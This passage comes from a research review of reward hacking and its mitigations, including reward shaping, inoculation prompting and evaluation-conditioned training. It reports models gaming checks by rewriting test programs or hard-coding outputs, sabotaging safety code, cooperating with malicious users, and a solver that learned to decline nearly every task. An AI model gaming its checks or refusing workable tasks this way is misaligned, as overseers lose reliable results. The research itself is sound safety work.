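| Discounting doubtful reward | Where reward models or annotators disagree | One that they all overrate |
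| Flattening high rewards | At scores far above the reference's | One that scores slightly above an honest answer |
| MONA | In outcomes the overseer can't foresee | One step that the overseer wrongly approves |
| Gradient regularisation | Where small changes have large effects on the score | One that follows a broad, gentle bias |

The designer can sometimes check these guesses before choosing a method. She can see whether her reward models disagree about known hacks, and whether those hacks score unusually high. For MONA, she needs to know whether people can judge a single step well without seeing its result. She can't compare the four methods' performance directly, because no study has tested them all on the same task.

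Combining these methods should help, since most hacks that get past one aren't especially likely to get past the others. Flattery is an exception. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer flattering ones, every reward model will learn to reward flattery. A flattering answer needs no chain of steps and may score only a little above an honest one. The reward may also rise gently with the amount of flattery, without a sharp peak. Each method could therefore fail to prevent flattery, and so could a max-min objective if its assumptions about the true reward are wrong.

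### Penalising a known hack

A designer who already knows about a hack can penalise it directly instead of guessing where the proxy fails. The difficulty is recognising the hack automatically, which *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does in four steps.

1. They train a new reward network to tell a language model's answers after RLHF from its answers before. This reconstructs what the training rewarded.
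2. They split the reconstructed reward into many small features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts.
3. They collect 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers and mark the features that contribute unusually much to the reward in those answers.
4. They train the language model again with a reward equal to the unmarked features minus a multiple of the marked ones.

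For a reward that favoured long answers, they marked 22 features, including needless elaboration, repetition, caveats and padding. The table compares the approach with more general ones. The first two columns of results come from a test with a known true reward, and the last comes from a separate test of excessive caution.

| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
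|---|---|---|---|
| Original RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clipping high rewards | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Ignoring the marked features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Penalising the marked features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

Penalising the marked features worked better than ignoring them. It is a deliberate exaggeration, since ignoring them already leaves what Beigi and colleagues consider the legitimate part of the reward. One likely reason it worked better is that the second round of training includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its hacked version. If a padded answer and a concise one earn the same reward once the marked features are ignored, their relative odds don't change, so the padding stays. Penalising the padding makes the concise answer more likely. Penalising the marked features didn't reduce refusals of harmful requests, which were 91.2%,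 compared with 89.8% before.

This method can only act on hacks the designer has examples of, and only after a first round of training has produced those examples. Osei's cleaning robot could cheat only by hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, so the list of hacks was complete, which is rare. Osei proves that if the program allows at most K such hacks in an episode, the true reward is at least the total gain in proxy reward minus K. Nobody can write a complete list for a language model, so a similar limit on known hacks would guarantee nothing about the rest.

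## Can it help to depart from the goal even when the goal is known exactly?

Most of the departures so far make up for errors in measuring the goal. But a designer who can measure the true goal exactly may still do better by training on something else. The learner may be too limited to find the best behaviour if the goal is its only reward. Or another part of the training set-up, such as a reference penalty, may pull the learner away from the goal, so the reward has to be made stronger to offset it.

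### Rewards for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the designer's score from the reward that drives learning. Let h be everything that happens during an agent's lifetime if it learns from a reward r, and let F(h) be the designer's score for that lifetime. The optimal reward is then

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h),

where the average covers all the environments in which the agent might find itself. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem.

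In one of their experiments, Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's score is the number of time steps the agent is not hungry, and a meal satisfies it for one step. Water adds nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. The agent learns by Q-learning over 75,000 steps, and its reward depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 such reward functions.

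| Agent's condition | Designer's score | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the first two rows matter most. The 0.04 difference between them makes drinking rewarding in itself. Given unlimited time, Q-learning would discover from the food reward alone that drinking makes later meals possible, but with the extra reward the agent learns to drink much sooner. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst.

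Only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 worked well. Some rewards made the absence of thirst so valuable that the agent drank far more and ate too little. The designer would have seen this immediately from her score, because in this experiment she can measure exactly what she wants.

A second experiment put food in boxes that the agent had to open, but no food appeared until halfway through its life. The true score was therefore zero for the first 10,000 steps, whatever the agent did. The best reward gave the agent a slight advantage for opening boxes even when they were empty. The agent learned early on to open them, and began eating as soon as food appeared.

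In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that the best reward depends on how the agent is limited. They simulated a bird looking for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The designer gives 1 point per worm, and when the bird eats one, a new worm immediately appears elsewhere. The bird can see the worm only when standing on it and can't remember which places it has found empty. It plans as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, which is false.

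They added a reward for novelty. An action's novelty is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. The best reward they found weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| True reward | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked, and plans accordingly | 115.3 |

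With the true reward, the bird did far worse than one moving at random. A worm stays where it is until the bird eats it, so a bird that keeps returning to the same empty spot can starve. The novelty reward leads it to places it hasn't visited recently, which partly substitutes for a memory.

Sorg and colleagues used a different reward when the bird had a different limitation. In another grid, it couldn't tell apart two positions inside a dark room, so it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. They penalised it for being in places where its predictions were poor. It then took the long way round, and its score rose from 13.8 to 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the 90.3 of the best known route. A rounded version of the same reward also worked in a grid with a strong wind as the obstacle.

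Searching for these rewards takes many simulated lifetimes. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a way to improve the reward gradually from the agent's experience during its life.

### Learning to tell cases apart

A designer can also get better results by leaving part of the goal out of training and putting it back afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied this with a neural network that diagnoses chest X-rays. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. The usual approach is to put this ratio into training by minimising

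loss = −w × ln(probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis),

where w is 99 times as large for pneumonia as for anything else. The alternative is to train with equal weights and adjust the network's probabilities later. If the network gives pneumonia a probability q, the adjusted figure is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

This formula turns a probability of 1% into 50%, so the system reports pneumonia whenever q is above 1%. If the network's probabilities are accurate, this is the right decision rule for the stated costs. Training with the weights minimises the quantity the designer uses to judge the result, so one might expect it to do at least as well.

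Training with the weighted loss did worse than training with equal weights and adjusting afterwards. The weighted loss on new X-rays averaged 0.805 with the first method and 0.749 with the second. The second method was ahead after every pass through the data and in all five runs. It also did better on two standard collections of small labelled photographs, where Autor and colleagues gave extra weight to the class that was hardest to recognise.

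| Task and heavily weighted class | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-10, cats | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-100, maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 |

The final decisions differed less, because a somewhat worse probability often leads to the same decision. On a measure that weights correct classifications by importance, the scores for cats were 0.988 and 0.989. For two of the four chest conditions, there was no average difference on this measure.

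Autor and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two things that a loss function encourages: choosing the right answer given what the network already knows, and learning to tell cases apart. Heavy weights encourage the right choices but can reduce the reward for learning.

For example, suppose a network assigns a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia. With more training, it could separate them into two equal groups with chances of 20% and 80%. Under weighted training, its best outputs for these groups are 96.1% and 99.7%, so learning the distinction hardly changes them. Doing so lowers the weighted loss by 15%, compared with 28% for the unweighted loss. If only pneumonia cases counted, the network could minimize its loss by always predicting pneumonia, without using the X-ray.

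This explanation fits the photographs better than the X-rays. As Autor and colleagues note, weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at some extreme probabilities. If the group starts at 1% and splits into 0.2% and 1.8%, learning the distinction lowers the weighted loss by 15% but the unweighted loss by only 7%. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the X-ray training data, so many of the useful distinctions may have been in this low range. Another possible cause is that heavy weights let a few images dominate, which could make training noisy or encourage the network to memorise those images. The experiments don't separate these causes.

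The later adjustment works because a classifier produces a short list of probabilities, which the designer can weight by how bad each mistake would be. This is harder with a model that writes whole essays or controls a car, because it produces no such list.

### Correcting for the pull of the reference

A reference penalty makes the trained model inherit its reference model's behavior, including behavior that users dislike. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, propose exaggerating the reward to compensate. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer moves first by choosing a reward, and training then produces the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty of fixed strength. The designer should therefore choose the reward that leads to the most useful policy, even if that reward misstates what users want.

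In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. With these true values as rewards, the formula for the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of a neutral answer by e¹, from about 0.11 to about 0.30. The model is neutral 23% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the designer instead sets the rewards to 0 and 3, the formula multiplies the original odds by e³, to about 2.2. The model is neutral 69% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.69.

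In this example, exaggerating the reward has the same effect as weakening the penalty, so tripling the difference between the two rewards is equivalent to cutting β to a third. If the user cared only about these two values, the designer could drop the penalty and get a value of 2. Wang and colleagues keep the penalty to prevent incoherent text and reward hacking. These dangers exist only if the stated values leave something out, so the goal isn't quite as well known as the example assumes.

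To limit the danger, they require every reward to lie between 0 and a cap, B. Any response can then become at most e^(B/β) times as likely as under the reference, so the KL divergence is at most B/β. With B = 3 and β = 1, for instance, the maximum factor is about 20.

Their main theorem says which reward is best within this limit. For each prompt, there is a threshold m. Responses that the user values above m should get the full reward B, and responses below m should get 0. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy achieves. This follows from how the average changes when the designer slightly raises the reward of one response y:

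change in average value per unit of reward = π(y) × (value of y − average value) / β.

The designer should raise y's reward to the cap B if y is better than average, since raising it always helps, and lower it to 0 if y is worse than average. In the political example with a cap of 3, the threshold is 1.69, so the rewards of 0 and 3 are the best possible.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows the user's values. In practice, Wang and colleagues use a learned reward model instead, which can change the result completely. For instance, the proxy in the earlier three-response example scores the hack at 10 and the better answer at 2. Applying the threshold rule to this proxy at β = 1 gives these policies.

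| Cap B | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Hack | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 89.3% | 0.3% | 1.88 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 95.6% | 0.3% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 61.0% | 26.1% | 12.9% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 49.9% | 21.3% | 28.8% | −0.51 |

With a cap of 3 or 4, the rule rewards the better answer and the hack equally, so the hack stays rare and the true reward is far above the reference's 1.29. But at a cap of about 4.5, the hack becomes common enough to push the average proxy reward above 2. The better answer then falls below the threshold and gets no reward, while the hack still gets the full reward. The proxy continues to rise, so the designer wouldn't notice the change from it. All four policies still beat the one that the uncapped proxy produces at the same β, which has a true reward of −3.97.

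Wang and colleagues mostly use a smooth threshold, a sigmoid centred on m, because a sharp one is sensitive to small errors. This resembles the flattened reward that Fu and colleagues used, but Wang and colleagues set the threshold for each prompt according to what the steered policy can achieve, and estimate it from ten responses sampled from the reference policy.

The method was tested only on inference-time alignment, which uses a reward to adjust a model's word choices as it writes and leaves its parameters unchanged. Of the two steering methods used, ARGS scores possible continuations directly, while controlled decoding trains a separate network to predict the final reward. The table gives the average score from the learned reward model for two 8-billion-parameter models on two sets of prompts.

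| Model and prompts | Steering method | No steering | Original reward | Exaggerated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP | Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

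The improvement is consistent but mostly modest. A weaker penalty probably doesn't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength that worked best with the original reward and used it for every method. The position of the threshold also seems to matter. For Qwen on the SHP prompts, replacing the threshold with the reference's average reward lowered the score from 3.40 to 3.30 with ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 with controlled decoding.

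The scores come from the same reward model that guided the writing, so they can't rule out hacking. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the new method's answers with those produced with the original reward. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers as equal or better 66.8% of the time. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods could also score above 50%. The result suggests that the gains are real but doesn't show how large they are.

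### Paying a solver and an auditor

When a designer trains two models together, rewarding each for what she values may not produce the combination she wants. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. The principal (the person or organisation in charge) assigns a value to each outcome. For example, a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1, a mistake it catches is worth 0.5, and a mistake it misses is worth −1. The rewards used in training can differ from these values.

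Punishing the solver more for mistakes seems an obvious way to get better answers. But if the solver makes fewer mistakes, the auditor earns less from checking and learns to check less often, and the solver can then return to its old habits. In a simple version of the model, the point at which neither could gain by changing its behaviour is

share of good answers = (c − a)/(c + f) and share of answers audited = g/d.

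Here c is the auditor's reward for catching a mistake, a is what it loses by doing an audit, and f is its penalty for a false alarm. The solver gains g from a bad answer, perhaps because earlier training rewarded confident guesses, and d is how much more reward it gets for a good answer than for a bad one that the auditor catches.

Suppose the auditor gains c = 1 for catching a bad answer, loses a = 0.1 for each check, and loses a further f = 0.5 if the checked answer was good (a false alarm). The solver gains g = 0.2 from a bad answer and loses d = 1 if caught. In equilibrium, 60% of answers are good and the auditor checks 20% of all answers. Doubling the solver's punishment d halves the share checked but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. Removing the false-alarm penalty f raises the share of good answers to 90%. A principal who dislikes false alarms may therefore do better by not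 penalising them, or by penalising them less than she would like.

This balance point isn't stable in general, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. A program chooses one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, measures the principal's value on fresh problems, and chooses again. It favours sets that have done well recently but keeps trying those whose performance is still uncertain.

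The experiment used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, a solver and an auditor, on programming problems. The solver could write a program or decline to answer, and the auditor could write a test intended to expose a bug. At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses were incorrect programs. Training with changing rewards reduced this to 28.6%, which is 52% lower than the 59.8% reached with the best fixed alternative. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

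Rewarding something the principal values can go wrong, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they trained a solver alone. The principal values declining at 0.1 because it is better than a wrong answer. But when the solver got a positive reward for declining, it learned to decline almost every problem. By the principal's own values, a solver that has no auditor and is right at most 38% of the time earns at best 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24 per attempt, so declining is better. Once the solver stops trying, it gets no practice at writing correct programs.

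The main method still had this problem to some extent. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, it produced incorrect programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84% for a simple fixed reward. But it declined so often that its estimated value to the principal was lower than that of the original model. The search had found rewards that suited the training problems, and the best balance between attempting and declining was different on the new ones.

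### Would a better learner remove the need?

At least in the bird's case, designers could probably abandon these departures as learning algorithms improve. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's own. They tested this with a bird that could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. At eight steps, it could plan a path to any worm, and the true reward already produced the best behaviour. With no planning, the bird moved at random and no reward helped. A different reward was useful only between these extremes, where it sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

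Training without weights would also lose its advantage if the network could learn perfectly, because both methods would then lead to the same decisions. The designer would still need to account for the costs, but it wouldn't matter whether she did so during training or afterwards, when turning probabilities into decisions.

Some learning algorithms have systematic errors that a different reward can cancel. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) consider a common training method that omits a discount factor from its updates, and prove that a suitable reward can make the faulty update identical to the correct one. That reward would be unnecessary if the designer fixed the algorithm instead.

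The pull toward a reference policy, by contrast, comes from the objective itself. In the political example, perfect training on the unexaggerated reward gives the policy that is neutral 23% of the time, so a better learner would only reach that policy more reliably. To remove the need for exaggeration, the designer would have to weaken the penalty or find a less biased reference.

The solver and auditor could even become harder to manage if they were better learners. Their conflict comes from their separate rewards, so it doesn't disappear as they become more capable. Agarwal and colleagues rely on models adapting gradually, which lets the program change the rewards before the auditor has stopped checking. If the models adapted as soon as the rewards changed, the program would lose this advantage.

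### When the extra reward causes hacking

A reward that helps a weak learner can mislead a stronger one. The novelty reward makes the bird search efficiently when it can't remember where it has been. A bird that could see the worm and plan perfectly would probably spend much of its time on unfamiliar actions instead of eating, because novelty has most of the weight in its reward. Designers who improve the learner but keep the old helper reward could therefore create a hack that the true reward would not have encouraged.

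In a simple example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent in a grid earns 100 points for reaching the goal. The designer adds 50 points for entering the central square, as a hint of progress. Two visits to the centre earn as much as reaching the goal, so the agent can end up circling there. Potential-based shaping would avoid such loops, but Gupta and colleagues prove that it leaves the average update of a standard policy-gradient method unchanged, so it may not speed up learning either.

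Their remedy uses two levels of training. At the lower level, the agent learns from a mixture of the true reward and the helper reward. At the upper level, the program adjusts the mixture so that the resulting agent earns more true reward. In the grid, the program learned to penalise the central square. They also tried a deliberately misleading helper reward on a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, with a maximum score of 500. Adding the helper reward directly to the true reward gave a score of 9, while the two-level method reached 475. With a good helper reward, direct addition scored slightly higher than the two-level method, 499 against 487.

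Not every departure carries this risk. Training the X-ray network with equal weights doesn't give it a new target to exploit, since it still scores best by reporting accurate probabilities. Wang's exaggerated reward carries much more risk, because it pushes the model harder towards whatever the reward model overrates, and only the cap limits that push.

Searching for a reward is also safe only if the measured value is the true goal, because the search chooses whichever reward makes that value highest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the principal's value by running the solver's programs against known tests. If an AI judge supplied the value instead, the search would favour rewards that taught the solver and the auditor to satisfy the judge, including by fooling it.

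## Can training that openly permits a hack limit its harm?

A designer can leave a flawed reward as it is and change the task she gives the model. Suppose she trains a language model to write code and scores it with a test suite that the model can fool. During training, she asks for code that fools the tests. Once people start using the model, she asks for working code instead. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe this as changing the instructions to match the oversight, rather than improving the oversight, which is the usual remedy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) were testing the same idea at the time, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan suggested the name.

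Training that openly permits a hack deliberately moves the stated task away from the true goal. When a user asks for working code, a model that fools the tests scores well but fails the task. If the prompt instead asks for code that fools the tests, the same output is a correct response. The reward and the stated task then agree, though neither matches the true goal. The designer hopes that the model will hack only when asked to, while any useful skills carry over to ordinary requests.

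One training prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists some known hacks and asks the model to hack whenever it can. The stated reason is that this helps the developers find weaknesses in their training tasks, and the prompt describes hacking as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

### What the model learns with and without permission

A model rewarded for a hack can also learn to misbehave in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment, and inoculation prompting is meant to prevent it.

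1. When the prompt asks for working code, the untrained model rarely hacks, so training has to change it a lot to make hacking common.
2. One change that would do this is a greater general willingness to deceive people or ignore what they want, which also affects the model's behaviour on other tasks.
3. When the prompt asks for the hack, the model is already likely to produce it, and doing so is a way of following instructions. Training then needs to change much less.
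4. The changes that remain may depend on the request, which the designer removes after training.

In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses, the loss on a response is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A hacked answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a loss of 3.0. If the prompt raises that probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11, so the model has little left to learn from the answer.

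Tan and colleagues checked that the prompt's meaning matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speak Spanish when its prompt named it Bob, then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples reduced its learning of Spanish about as much as telling it outright that it speaks Spanish. Associating the name Alice with capital letters in a similar way had a weaker effect.

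Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for the result. Let h be the untrained model's hacking rate under an ordinary prompt and h′ its rate under the inoculation prompt. Let H be the rate that training produces under the prompt it uses. Then

hacking rate in use = h + k·(H − h′),

where k measures how much of the change carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose h = 2%, H = 100% and k = 0.8. A prompt that already makes the untrained model hack 90% of the time leaves a hacking rate of 10% in use. A vaguer prompt that makes it hack only 30% of the time leaves 58%.

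Asking for one trait during training can also keep the model from learning another that the designer wants, if the request already brings out both. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, using prompts that asked for brevity. The model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they trained on responses that were both empathetic and playful and asked for playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy, because asking for playfulness had already made its responses more empathetic.

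### Does the model stop hacking?

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions to programming problems. Every solution hard-coded the output for one visible test, so it passed that test without solving the problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It could still learn Python syntax and instruction-following from the hacked examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one to follow a style guide, worked much worse.

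They also tested whether prompts that produce more bad behaviour before training inoculate better, as the formula implies. Across four settings, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the Qwen experiment, none of the prompts made the model hack before training and inoculation still worked, which the formula can't explain.

Small changes in wording also matter. In a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), asking a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than asking it to "respond as if" it was. Requests to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions.

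*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the program that checks the solution, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the arithmetic is right.

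Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were hacks. That was enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to hack over 96% of the time after reinforcement learning, mostly by rewriting the checking program so that it always reported success. To inoculate the models, Khalifa and colleagues described this loophole in the training prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then exploited it nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never when the prompt no longer described it.

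### Limiting the spread of misbehaviour

Inoculation may prevent reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment, even if the hacking itself continues. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking and on unpopular tastes in art and music. All three datasets caused some emergent misalignment, and adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it in each case. The models still showed the narrow habits without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general and not those habits. To stop a particular hack, a designer therefore probably needs to describe that hack in the training prompt.

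The most realistic test comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to hack coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that these models went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Ordinary safety training after the hacking removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

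MacDiarmid and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had started using inoculation prompting to train its production models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites later Anthropic reports that the method was used in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that the method is practical at scale, but not how much those models would have misbehaved without it.

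### The behaviour can come back

Most of these tests used prompts unlike the ones in training. Dubiński and colleagues looked for prompts that bring the behaviour back. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a prompt, seven of these models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time.

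Restoring the training prompt raised the rate of the behaviour to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. It also returned in many runs when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A designer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have missed this.

Two features of reinforcement learning may reduce the problem. First, the model learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the training prompt with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the examples, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no effect. Training Qwen3-32B on its own responses didn't help in the same way.

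Second, models often reason before they answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on examples with written reasoning lowered the rate under the training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Some of that reduction may come from the format, since the rate was 6.3% when the reasoning text was removed but its markers were kept. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user wants them. They did not test reinforcement learning.

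Africa and Holmes tried to create a training prompt that users could not type. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its numerical representation until it stood for the bad behaviour. They used it as the inoculation prompt, then deleted it before deployment. The table shows how often three models of about 30 billion parameters hard-coded answers to new programming problems. Both kinds of inoculation also mixed clean examples into the training data, which may account for some of their success.

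| Method and prompt in use | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, hard-coding not requested | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| English inoculation, hard-coding not requested | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| New token, hard-coding not requested | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Untrained model, hard-coding requested | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |
| English inoculation, hard-coding requested | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
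| New token, hard-coding requested | 29.7% | 73.7% | 10.4% |

A model that hard-codes an answer on request is following instructions, and Gemma did so nearly every time even before training. The Qwen and OLMo results are more worrying because English inoculation made both models much more likely to hard-code on request than before training. The new token avoided this increase, but it failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment in other tests, and it hides bad behaviour without removing it. In tests with reckless sports advice, attackers with access to the model's parameters could find prompts that brought back much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo.

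### Practising the hack instead of the task

Inoculation prompting doesn't reduce hacking during training and can increase it, because the prompt gives the model a method it might never have found. This is acceptable if the hack only wastes a training run. It is more dangerous if the model can reach real systems, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation even without a prompt permitting hacks.

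Using the hack also teaches the model little about the intended task. In reinforcement learning, a response becomes more likely if its reward is above average. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of problems and fails the rest, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A correct solution then earns 0.6 more than average, so training strengthens it. If the model instead follows a prompt that describes a reliable hack, every response earns 1, so none is above average and training strengthens none of them. This removes the pressure to learn a general habit of cheating, but also to get better at the task.

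Khalifa and colleagues' results fit this argument. With inoculation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. True reward kept improving when they subtracted points for detected hacks, and it was highest, at about 0.78, when they removed the hacked examples before reinforcement learning began. Forbidding the hack in the prompt was no better than permitting it. A mild prohibition left true reward near 0.4, and a strict one reduced it to zero.

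Recontextualisation avoids some of this waste by using one prompt to produce the responses and another to train on them. Azarbal and colleagues introduced it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They sample responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model as if it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. Most of the responses are therefore honest attempts, from which the model can learn the task. If a response does hack and earns a high reward, the permissive prompt makes the hack less surprising. Training on the honest responses also teaches the model not to hack even when it has permission.

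Changing the prompt after the model has responded may weaken the protection. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's group also took finished episodes that contained hacking, rewrote their prompts to permit it, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent. Recontextualisation during reinforcement learning, which this experiment didn't test, might work better.

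### Describing the evaluator instead

To write an inoculation prompt, the designer must know what to permit, which Wichers and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their preliminary results also suggest that the protection may weaken over longer training. A broad description can sometimes help. Tan and colleagues neutralised a hidden trigger for bad behaviour by mentioning "an unusual token" in the training prompt without saying which one, though the designer still had to suspect that a trigger existed.

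*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that describe the evaluator rather than the hack. During training, the prompt includes a label for how the evaluator is biased or how easily the model can mislead it. In use, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. This method relies on the model to generalize from weak evaluators to a strong one, whereas inoculation prompting tries to stop hacking learned in training from carrying over to use.

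Harris and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles with four different slants, each labelled correctly. They then asked it for articles under the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

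In the other experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to decide whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The label described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the trained model was used, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible. The model then accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Results varied widely across the nine runs because three never learned to use the label.

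The reward in that experiment was also less flawed than it looks. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it, so the model could tell from the labels when honesty would earn more. Without labels, if all values of s were equally likely, accepting a wrong answer would earn an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, and the model could do as well by accepting everything. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend honest behaviour from fairly strict evaluators to a stricter one, but not that labels would help if every evaluator in training rewarded the same mistake.

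## How strong should the departure be, and when is it better to repair the proxy?

The best penalty strength depends on the true reward, which designers usually can't measure, so they need some other way to choose it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) did use the true reward to tune the reference penalty that it compared with its own method, as Laidlaw and colleagues had. In each of three control tasks, it tried 28 combinations of penalty type and strength, trained three policies with each, and kept the combination with the highest true reward.

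### Choosing a strength without the true reward

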